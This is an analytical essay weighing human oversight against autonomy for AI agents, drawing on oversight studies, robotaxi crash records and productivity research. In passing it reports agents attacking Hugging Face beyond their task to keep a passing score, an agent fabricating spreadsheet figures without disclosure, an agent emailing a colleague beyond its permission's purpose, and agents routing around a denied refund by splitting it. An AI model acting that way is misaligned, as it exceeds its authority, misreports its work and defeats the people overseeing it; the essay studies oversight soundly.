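A reviewer who doesn't know where to look won't be helped by paying more attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they often missed the defects that passed the checks and were highly confident when they did.

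Many of them did check the code, but with general tests that could not have revealed the defect. Some saw evidence of the defect but misread it. In separate interviews, a user recalled that an AI system had cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it". This supports Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously. It is also worrying for anyone relying on better models to make supervision easier, because the errors that remain may be mainly those that look right.

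Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that besides approving actions, developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it as it ran and reviewed the result. But because the agent's code was hard to review, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. These developers would have missed the silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues described.

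*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. If a refund request shows only the amount and the name, even a careful employee can't tell that £40 is the last third of a £120 refund.

### Agents that call people in

If people can't check everything, agents could ask for help when they need it. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, and his research partner, Lilach Mollick, proposed a version of this in August 2026. They suggest a "Twilight Factory" as an alternative to the "dark factory" some companies want, where agents do all the work between the instructions and the result. In a Twilight Factory, agents would do most of the work, but a separate facilitator agent would decide when to bring in a person.

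It would call people in for approval, for example before an agent spends money or contacts an outsider, and for expertise that the agents lack. It would also ask people for ideas, because AI systems tend to produce similar ones. Finally, it would call people in when a decision is interesting, a reason close to Bainbridge's argument about practice. Mollick warns that if agents make all the interesting decisions, people will stop developing the judgement they need later. They would then also be worse at approvals.

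Agents already sometimes ask for help. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Most of these stops had little to do with danger. Claude offered a choice between approaches in 35% of them and asked for approval before acting in only 11%. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

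How well a system chooses which work to pass to people can greatly affect how much they have to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For each system to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

Mollick has not tested his proposal, and it could fail. An agent can't ask about an error it hasn't noticed, and Rabanser and colleagues found that on open-ended tasks recent models had not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures. If the facilitator runs on the same model as the other agents, it may miss the same errors.

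An agent may also notice the problem and carry on. Mollick notes that none of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been set up to ask a person for anything. But many of them had acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, so they might not have asked even if they could. Asking would have taken time and perhaps lost them a passing score. An agent acting as facilitator would need the power to halt the other agents and a score that doesn't depend on whether they finish.

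Mollick asked two agents to help with a task, and one of them emailed a colleague of his. He had earlier given it permission to send email, so a facilitator that only checked permissions would not have asked him. It would have had to recognise that permission given for one purpose didn't extend to this one, which is the kind of judgement people are there to provide.

Approval fatigue would return if agents asked questions too often. If a company runs 100 agents and each asks five questions a day, an employee who spends a minute on each question needs more than eight hours to answer them all, so she will soon spend less than a minute on each.

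### When a person's control is real

Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic would benefit commercially without that requirement, but its experiment supports the argument in the case of routine programming. The experiment offers much less support in the case of bank transfers or medical orders. Those decisions are rarer, people can take longer over each one, and the result may be impossible to undo.

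A reviewer is most likely to reduce harm if she sees only a few requests, expects some of them to be bad, and can see what each would do before it happens. It also helps if she still does some of the work herself. A company can test whether this is enough by planting harmful requests and counting how many she refuses. If she refuses 40 out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for $c$ runs from 67% to 89%, and the company knows her approval is worth keeping. Bainbridge advised against artificially making a machine fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. But people usually trust agents too much, so a little distrust might be useful.

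Her refusal also has to stop the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a user denies permission. If an agent can get around her refusal by splitting a rejected refund into smaller payments, the shop still needs a cap on total refunds per customer.

Approvals that catch little can be worse than no approvals, because they make other precautions seem unnecessary. Suppose the shop's manager raises the agent's £50 refund limit to £500 because an employee will now approve each payment. If the employee catches 13.6% of fraudulent refunds, the same share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, the expected loss from an attempt to steal the maximum rises from £50 to £432.

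## Driving automation as a test of the claim

A driver who supervises a car that steers itself is in much the same position as an employee who approves an agent's refunds. For cars, though, insurers and police have recorded crashes at several levels of autonomy for years. Mitchell and colleagues mention autonomous vehicles as one of the more visible kinds of autonomous system, but they don't check their claim that risk rises with autonomy against the crash records.

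### The SAE levels

SAE International, which sets engineering standards for vehicles, ranks driving automation in six levels.

| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns the driver or brakes in an emergency | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watch constantly |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Take over when the car asks |
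| 4 | Drives itself within set limits, and stops safely if it can't continue | Nothing, within those limits |
| 5 | Drives itself anywhere | Nothing |

This scale ranks cars by the person's role, so it is closer to Feng and colleagues' scale for agents than to the five levels in the Hugging Face paper. The driver is responsible at every moment at Level 2 and can sleep in the back at Level 4. At Level 3 she may look away but must be ready to take over suddenly, the situation Bainbridge warned about.

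A Level 4 car is not fully autonomous in Mitchell and colleagues' strict sense. It can only steer, brake and accelerate in places its operator has approved, and it can't write code to give itself new abilities. Crash records can therefore test whether risk rises with each increase in autonomy, but not whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents.

### When the driver shares control

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, has looked for a safety benefit from Level 2 systems. IIHS (2024) describes two studies of the same Nissan and BMW models, the first of which used insurance claims. Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, but adding Nissan's Level 2 system brought no further reduction. BMW's Level 2 system had no statistically significant extra benefit either.

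Insurance claims include many low-speed bumps on roads where few people would switch the system on, and these could hide a benefit. For the second study, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore used police records from 17 states and counted only the kinds of crash that a Level 2 system might prevent. Rogues with warnings, emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, hit the vehicle in front 54% less often than Rogues with none of these. With the Level 2 system, the reduction was 62%, which looks like a further drop of about 17%.

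Cicchino then compared fast roads with slow ones. Drivers use the Level 2 system most on fast roads, so if it prevented crashes, the gap in crash rates between Rogues with and without it should have been larger there, but the gap was the same on both. Rogues with the system were also more likely to have good headlights, and the gap was widest after dark. She concluded that there was no clear evidence that the system prevents crashes.

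Neither study could establish whether a car's Level 2 system was on when it crashed, and newer systems may be better. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, has said that some designs may increase the danger by making drivers complacent, which fits the laboratory studies of supervisors' attention. But the crash records suggest that risk stays about the same when a driver goes from emergency braking and cruise control to Level 2.

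### When nobody is at the wheel

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a Level 4 taxi service in several American cities. At least four comparisons of its cars with human drivers exist, with different funders. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) received funding from California's motor vehicle department. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of insurance claims, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises. IIHS published its own study in July 2026 and describes it in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Waymo also publishes its own figures, most recently for driving up to June 2026.

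| Study | Waymo's driverless miles | Human benchmark | Waymo compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Shladover | 1.0 million | Uber drivers in San Francisco | 9% fewer crashes |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Drivers in general | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Drivers in the same areas and years | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
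| Waymo | 271.3 million | Drivers in the same areas | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer serious ones |

Waymo's methods come from peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers. One covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

The IIHS study is the most useful check on Waymo's figures, although it relies on crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplies. It found only 64 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation, and the 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction runs from about 60% to 76%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. The Austin result means very little, because Collision Repair Mag notes that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance in which human drivers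 would have had about two crashes at the study's overall rate.

In its own comparison, Waymo raises the human injury figure because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. This adjustment favours Waymo's cars and is reasonable, but the true share of unreported crashes may differ in the cities where Waymo operates. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

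Driverless cars also often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found no passengers in 52% of driverless crashes across all the companies that report to the federal government. Among the more severe crashes, someone was hurt in 14% of those with an empty car, 44% of those with passengers, and 66% of those involving human drivers. If Waymo's crashes follow the same pattern and every car had carried passengers, the 82% reduction would shrink to about 72%. With both corrections, it would still be about 59%. Waymo adds that its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, a measure that doesn't depend on whether anyone is inside.

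### Two companies at the same level

Chen and Shladover also counted crashes for Cruise, another company that ran driverless cars in San Francisco:

| Who drove | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Automated cars with a safety driver, several companies | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, no driver | 1.0 million | 14 | 14.1 |
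| Cruise, no driver | 0.7 million | 44 | 60.5 |

The rates are much higher than in the IIHS study because they include minor bumps. With 14 crashes, Waymo's true rate could have been from about 8 to 24 per million miles, so its cars could have been safer or more dangerous than Uber's drivers. Cruise's range is about 44 to 81, well above the others. Automated-car companies have to report even the smallest contact, while Uber drivers may not report minor ones, so part of Cruise's gap with Uber may come from reporting. But reporting doesn't explain Cruise's gap with Waymo, whose driverless cars fell under the same federal rules.

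Cruise and Waymo both operated at Level 4, yet Cruise crashed about four times as often. Judging Level 4 by Waymo alone would miss this difference, but IIHS could calculate a driverless crash rate only for Waymo because no other company had published enough mileage. A company with a bad record has less reason to publish its mileage, so the available rates may make driverless cars in general look safer than they are.

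Jang describes a similar problem in the federal crash reports. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a researcher who searches the reports from 2021 to 2024 for cars with no operator finds 455 Waymo crashes and one other crash.

### Is there a dip?

For driving, the evidence suggests that risk stays roughly flat up to Level 2 and is much lower in Waymo's Level 4 cars, which are beyond the point where people and machines share control. This pattern contradicts the strongest reading of Mitchell and colleagues' claim, that risk rises with each increase in autonomy.

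The insurance study comes closest to comparing driver-assisted and driverless cars directly, because it also compared Waymo with newer cars that have modern driver assistance. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these cars. By the same figures, the newer cars had only about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than cars in general. Most of the drop in claims therefore occurs between assisted drivers and driverless cars. But the study doesn't show how often the drivers had a Level 2 system switched on, and none of these comparisons covers Level 3, where a dangerous handover seems most likely.

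The dip also doesn't show that removing the human driver made the cars safer. Waymo's cars differ from private Level 2 cars in their sensors, software, maps, maintenance and the roads they use. The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such drivers travel.

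A fairer test would compare the same car on the same roads with and without a safety driver. The IIHS study counted 25 police-reportable Waymo crashes while a person was supervising, but dividing that count by the miles driven would not give a rate that can be fairly compared with the driverless one. A company removes the safety driver once the software is good enough and its engineers know the area well, so the driverless miles come from better software on more familiar roads. The same problem arises when a company upgrades an agent's model and removes its approval step in the same month.

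Each time a safety driver takes over, engineers can simulate what the car would have done otherwise to estimate whether the takeover prevented a crash or caused one. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators and includes both real and simulated collisions. If safety drivers prevent ten crashes and cause two by taking over when they shouldn't, they are still worth having, however good the software is. These estimates depend on the simulation correctly predicting how other drivers would have reacted.

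### What the crash rates leave out

Waymo has had a series of recalls despite its low crash rates. One addressed cars driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo finished updating all 2,895 affected cars by 17 November 2025, yet most of the reported incidents came after the update, according to RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026). The federal road safety agency is now investigating whether the fix worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency is also looking into a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica. Waymo says the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child.

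In at least 13 incidents, Waymo's cars also drove onto freeways closed for construction (Motor1, *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*, 2026). The company recalled 3,871 cars and kept them off freeways while it worked on a fix. At the end of November, it recalled all 4,488 of its cars because of problems with closed freeway lanes and a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

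A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash rate, even if only luck kept the children safe. The freeway incidents happened on roads that both IIHS and Waymo leave out of their comparisons, so a low crash rate on city streets is little help in judging how the same car will do on a freeway. When Waymo found the freeway problem, it withdrew a freeway permission but left the cars just as autonomous on city streets.

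The recalls also point to a risk that human drivers don't share. Waymo's cars run similar software, so a fault in one car is usually present in thousands of others. In a recall over flooded roads, regulators estimated that all 3,791 recalled cars had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

Suppose 4,488 people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a certain mistake on any given day. Four or five of them will make it on a typical day. Now suppose 4,488 cars share a fault that appears only in weather that comes one day in 1,000. The average number of mistakes per day is the same, but for years there may be none, and then every car makes the mistake at once. A long, clean record is much weaker evidence of safety in the second case. (The advantage of shared software is that a fix, if it works, reaches every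 car too.)

The other gap in the evidence concerns deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to tell whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Its percentages imply that its cars had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. That is good evidence about serious crashes as a group, but not about rare disasters.

### From roads to software

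The comparison with cars also has to allow for how different an AI agent's work is from driving.

| | Driverless taxi | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Carrying people around a mapped area | Almost anything its tools allow |
| Harm | Mostly crashes, which leave visible damage | Includes leaks and wrong payments, which people may never notice |
| Exposure | Miles driven | No agreed unit |
| Regulator | Receives crash reports and can investigate defects | Often receives no report of individual failures |
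| Attackers | Nobody routinely plants instructions in the road | Anyone who can send the agent text can try |

Exposure is the least obvious of these differences, but calculating a rate requires it. Waymo's record is useful because the company publishes the miles its cars drive. For the attack on Hugging Face, the equivalent figure is the number of agents launched, which OpenAI has not published. To compare its agents with its employees, a firm needs to count the tasks each handled, including those in which nothing went wrong.

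Driverless cars can also get some human help. When a Waymo car encounters something unusual, it can request information from a remote worker, much as agents would in Mollick's Twilight Factory. Waymo also formally reviews the safety of new software before using it to carry passengers without a driver, whereas a user can often give a software agent more autonomy by changing a setting.

The finding about shared control probably applies best to AI agents, because it depends more on people than on cars. A person who is nominally in charge may add little protection, and a machine that does all of a narrow job may do less harm than one that shares it. But the job has to be narrow enough for someone to measure how well the machine does it. Handling the kitchenware shop's refunds under £50 on recent orders is a narrow job, a bit like driving in a mapped city, while working with a logged-in browser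 is more like driving anywhere.

The shop could let its agent process small refunds while an employee checks every one carefully. If she finds no wrong payments in 300 refunds, the true error rate is probably below 1%, and the shop can compare that with its employees' error rate before it stops the checks. But the result would apply only to requests like those 300, and a thief who learns that the checks have stopped can write different ones.

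## Whether benefits rise with autonomy

An agent that makes more mistakes than the kitchenware shop's employees may still be worth using if it saves enough time and money. So when the shop decides how much autonomy to allow, it needs to consider both the risk and the benefit of each increase.

### Benefits in the paper and its appendix

Mitchell and colleagues accept that some benefits may grow with autonomy, mainly assistance, efficiency, equity and relevance (results that suit the individual user). An agent that needs less guidance can take on more of its user's work. But they find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, which is one reason they prefer semi-autonomous agents.

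Their appendix is hard to square with that finding. It lists a benefit at the fifth level for six of the fourteen values:

| Value | Benefit at level four | Benefit at level five |
|---|---|---|
| Assistiveness | Manages whole workflows | Automates complex processes completely |
| Efficiency | Improves complex workflows | Automates as much as possible |
| Flexibility | Coordinates complex systems | Connects to every system |
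| Humanlikeness | Behaves in complex human-like ways | Interacts very naturally |
| Relevance | Understands context deeply | Is fully aware of context and adapts to it |
| Sustainability | Finds new climate solutions | May find breakthrough solutions |

Perhaps they mean that level five has no clear benefit over level four. The entries fit that reading fairly well, since most at level five are stronger versions of the ones beside them, and none includes a task that a level-four agent couldn't do. They could also mean that nobody has demonstrated the benefits, or that the harms outweigh them. Only the first reading implies that a developer would lose no clear benefit by stopping at level four.

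### How much autonomy is worth having

Suppose the expected harm per refund is the same as in the invented Shop A, where it rises with every level, and add some invented benefits:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | £2 | £5 | £9 | £13 | £14 |
| Expected harm | £1 | £2 | £4 | £7 | £15 |
| Benefit minus harm | £1 | £3 | £5 | £6 | −£1 |

The shop does best at level four, even though risk has risen at every step on the way there. Going from level three to level four adds £4 of benefit and £3 of harm, so it is worth doing. Going from level four to level five adds £1 of benefit and £8 of harm. In general, a step from level $a$ to the next is worth taking if

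$$B(a+1) - B(a) > R(a+1) - R(a)$$

where $B$ is the benefit and $R$ the expected harm.

If better guardrails halved the harm at every level, level five would be worth £6.50 per refund. The shop should still stop at level four, which would then be worth £9.50. Supporters of full autonomy therefore have to show that its benefits exceed its harms and that it beats the best semi-autonomous alternative.

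The best level of autonomy is where the benefit curve is furthest above the harm curve. If autonomy $a$ varies continuously from 0 to 1, with a benefit of $12a$ and a harm of $10a^2$, the gap is widest at $a = 0.6$, where the two curves are equally steep. If guardrails halve the harm to $5a^2$, the gap keeps widening all the way to 1, so full autonomy becomes the best choice. The guardrails change the best level here because this harm curve has no jump at full autonomy.

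Stopping at the first step that makes things worse can miss a better level beyond it, because a middle level can be worse than the levels on either side. Shared control of a car may be one such middle level. Rare disasters also make the rule hard to apply. If the last step gains £1 per refund but adds a chance of a £10 million disaster, that chance has to stay below 1 in 10 million per refund for the step to be worthwhile, and no shop could verify that by testing.

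### People, AI and both together

The invented benefits flatten near the top. Whether real ones do depends partly on what people add to an AI system's work.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, repeated the analysis for generative AI. Both use Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

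| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. This is a demanding comparison, since a company may not know in advance whether the person or the AI will do better. Choosing the better one after seeing the results also slightly overstates how well it performs.

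The difference between AI alone and AI with a person shows what the person adds, although neither analysis varies an agent's autonomy by degrees. In the 2024 analysis, the person's contribution depended on who was better at the task alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better (an effect size of 0.46), but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better (an effect size of −0.54).

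One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. When the task was to identify birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If so, keeping a person in charge may become less valuable as models improve, even if the person works just as hard.

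Most of the older experiments asked people to choose from a fixed set of options, a much narrower task than running a refund department. The newer result comparing combinations with the better of the person or the AI alone uses only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although that could reflect other differences between the experiments.

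### Agents with and without people

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, gave 16 office tasks to 48 freelancers and four agents. On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average, while the estimated costs for two of the agents were $0.94 and $2.39. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower.

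Those savings shrink when someone has to check the work. If the more expensive agent does each task first, a person checks the result, and a freelancer redoes half of the tasks from scratch, the agent saves money only if a check costs less than about $10. Some failures were also hard to spot. One agent couldn't read scanned bills, so it filled a spreadsheet with plausible made-up numbers and didn't mention it.

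Wang and colleagues compared agents with people and did not vary the agents' autonomy, but one side finding is more relevant to whether benefits rise with autonomy. Freelancers who used AI for a single step worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who handed it the whole task worked 17.7% slower. However, the freelancers chose how to use AI, and judging by the study's percentages, only about three of the 48 handed over a whole task.

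*HAS-Bench* (2026) varied human involvement while keeping the same model, GPT-4.1. On research tasks, the agent succeeded on 13.3% of first attempts when it worked alone and 66.7% when a human participant shared the initiative. Giving the participant still more control improved average results, but the effect varied by task. GPT-4.1 is well behind current models, so a newer agent might lose much less by working alone. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) reports a similar advantage in office work, where 20 experts using agents outperformed agents alone at every difficulty level.

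More autonomy can also help. In *Human Tool* (2026), researchers let an agent run the workflow and call on people when it needed their judgement, much as the facilitator would in Mollick's Twilight Factory. On a creative task, the average quality score, assigned by a language model, rose from 58.56 to 68.38. Comparisons by people also showed an improvement. The agent had more autonomy over coordination because it took over the planning and progress tracking. People kept much of the judgement and could spend more of their time on substantive decisions.

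How people take part seems to matter as much as how many of them do. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) reports on 1,482 sessions with simulated team members. Adding members could lower performance when nobody coordinated the work, but performance improved when the team had a shared memory and one member had to approve selected actions. So, at least with simulated people, an approval step can sometimes improve the work as well as prevent harm.

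These tests mostly favour something between full control and full autonomy. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) also takes this view, arguing that human expertise is most valuable at a few important decisions. It describes a research system with seven settings, from fully automatic to approval at every stage.

### More code, but not many more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 software developers in their ordinary work as they adopted three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take on a whole task and return the result. The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier.

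| Tool | Commits (saved sets of changes) | Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | Releases (versions for users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Interactive agents | +109% | +65% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents | +34% | +72% | Not reported |
| All three together | +180% | +150% | +30% |

Developers did far more coding but released only somewhat more software. The estimated 30% increase in releases is based entirely on the two less autonomous generations of tools, because the autonomous agents couldn't publish a release themselves. Demirer and colleagues did not estimate the most autonomous tools' effect on releases, so their results don't show that these tools added nothing.

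The tools differ in more than autonomy. They came out years apart and ran on different models, and their users may have differed. Even among interactive agents, Claude Code raised commits by 199% and GitHub's agent by 43%. The effect on Claude Code's early adopters rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, though the tool was the same. Some adopters might have been entering a busy period anyway. But when Demirer and colleagues applied their method to two tools without AI, one had no lasting effect and the other raised commits by only 23%.

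They explain the gap between code and releases with a "weak link" model, in which each stage needs both the output of the stage before and some human effort. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by $A$ and people at the next stage work no harder, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

$$G = \left[\theta A^{-3} + (1-\theta)\right]^{-1/3}$$

Here $\theta$ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the one before. The exponents follow from an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means they are poor substitutes. If $\theta$ is 0.5, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. The remaining stages reduce the gain further.

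Even the extra releases may not have helped users much. Demirer and colleagues studied four app marketplaces and found more new apps overall, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the apps' first three months. A larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or whether people haven't found them yet.

### The best case for high autonomy

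The weak-link model also gives supporters of high autonomy a good argument. If human effort limits the gains, a company gets the full benefit only when it no longer needs people at any stage. Partial autonomy would look disappointing until the last person left the process, and then the benefit could jump.

The last reviewer may also be the last person who could catch an error, so removing that reviewer might sharply increase both benefit and harm. Evidence from lower levels of autonomy would then be a poor guide to either increase. Under the rule for choosing a level, a developer would have to estimate both increases before removing the reviewer.

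Speed and scale strengthen the argument. Suppose an agent takes a minute per step and waits half an hour for approval after every ten steps. A hundred steps then take 100 minutes of work and 300 minutes of waiting. If a company has one employee who can review 50 results a day and agents that can produce 1,000, either most results go out unreviewed or most of the agents sit idle. Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers say they can now do in minutes what used to take a day. That gain disappears if the result then waits a day for review.

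Agents may also do work that nobody would otherwise do. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a developer's report on its own AI system, includes a survey of 56 people who worked on the system. For the job of generating tasks, they rated 35.3% of their work as infeasible without AI. Comparing an agent with an employee makes little sense for such work, because no employee would do it. But this figure is the participants' own estimate, and it concerns the use of AI, so it doesn't show that the work required an unsupervised agent.

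Danger to people is another reason to use machines. Mitchell and colleagues mention robots that could defuse bombs or remove poisons. A person could control such a robot from a safe distance, so it would need autonomy only if the connection were unreliable or the person were too slow.

How strongly this counts against "no clear benefit" depends on the definition of full autonomy. Under the looser definition, a system is fully autonomous if it writes and runs new code, and the agents in Wang and colleagues' study used programs for nearly everything they did. Handling 10,000 records with a program has a clear benefit because it is faster and less prone to error than editing them by hand.

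Under the stricter definition, the agent must also be able to go beyond limits that people set in advance. An agent can work overnight, write thousands of programs and finish a long project inside a sealed workspace, so none of these benefits requires removing the limits. Supporters would need to identify a task that an agent can't do well within any limits people could sensibly set. Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion is much more convincing under this definition, though it would be stronger if they had looked for such a task and failed to find one.

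### Agents that advise people

In a column in the Gulf Times, the economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in 2024, says he would rather companies built agents that advise people than autonomous agents that decide for them. He also told *MIT Technology Review* that it is "a losing proposition" to market agents as replacements for people.

Part of his case is that people lose something even when the agent decides well, because making decisions and living with the results is how they learn and gain a sense of purpose. None of the studies of output would measure this loss of agency, because they look at how good the work is and how long it takes. He also expects autonomous agents to automate more jobs, which would make widely shared prosperity less likely.

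His most original argument is about bargaining. Most people are reluctant to push every negotiation to the brink, but a company could train an agent never to give way. Suppose a part costs a seller £10 to make and is worth £20 to a buyer. Two people might settle on £15, which leaves each side £5 better off. An agent that won't budge from £11 takes £9 of the gain for the buyer and leaves £1 for the seller. If both sides use such agents, some deals collapse. Say half do, and the two sides share the gain equally on average in the rest:

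| | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people bargain | £5 | £5 | £10 |
| Only the buyer has an unyielding agent | £9 | £1 | £10 |
| Both have unyielding agents | £2.50 | £2.50 | £5 |

Each side does better with an agent whether or not the other side has one, but when both have agents, both end up worse off than if neither did. This result depends on the agents' autonomy. The buyer gains by giving up control, because the seller gives in when she believes nobody will overrule the buyer's agent.

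The argument doesn't apply everywhere. Supermarkets already refuse to haggle, which does little harm where customers can shop elsewhere. A company could also tell its agent to seek fair deals, or tell its human negotiators to be ruthless. Acemoglu supports the argument with reasoning but gives no data on how agents bargain.

Limiting AI to giving advice can also make decisions worse. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, more than 95% of the systems left the final decision to a person, which made results worse when the AI alone outperformed the person. Someone who prefers advisers for the sake of human agency may therefore have to accept somewhat worse decisions. That seems a good trade for choosing a career, but less so for spotting fake reviews.

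### Who gains and who pays

In the bargaining example, when only the buyer has an agent, it moves £4 from the seller to the buyer and creates no new wealth. If researchers surveyed only the buyer, they would record a large benefit from autonomy.

The same thing can happen at the kitchenware shop. Suppose it lets its agent settle disputed refunds without an employee. This saves the shop £1 per dispute in wages and costs it 40p in mistaken payments, so it gains 60p. But the agent wrongly refuses some refunds, which costs customers an average of 90p across all disputes. The shop has a reason to go ahead even though it and its customers together lose 30p per dispute.

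Mitchell and colleagues write about risks to "people", which includes non-users. They warn, for example, that an agent with access to its user's phone conversations could publish intimate details about other people without their consent. Many of the benefits they list, however, go to the user. Similarly, in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stood to gain from the tests, while another company lost data.

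Agents can also shift work from one person to another. If a developer's agents submit far more pull requests, other developers may have to review them. Demirer and colleagues count the submissions but not the extra hours reviewers spend on them.

It isn't clear which workers gain most. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 developers up to the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the percentage gains were largest among the least active developers. Both findings could be right, because the least active developers may be experienced. The Utrecht study measured AI use and did not vary autonomy.

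If the shop had to compensate customers for wrongful refusals, its interests would align with theirs. Removing the employee would then cost it 30p per dispute, so it would keep her. Compensation works less well for harms that customers never discover, such as a leak of their details. It also wouldn't help an employee who lost her job to a good agent, since the agent would have harmed her without making a mistake.
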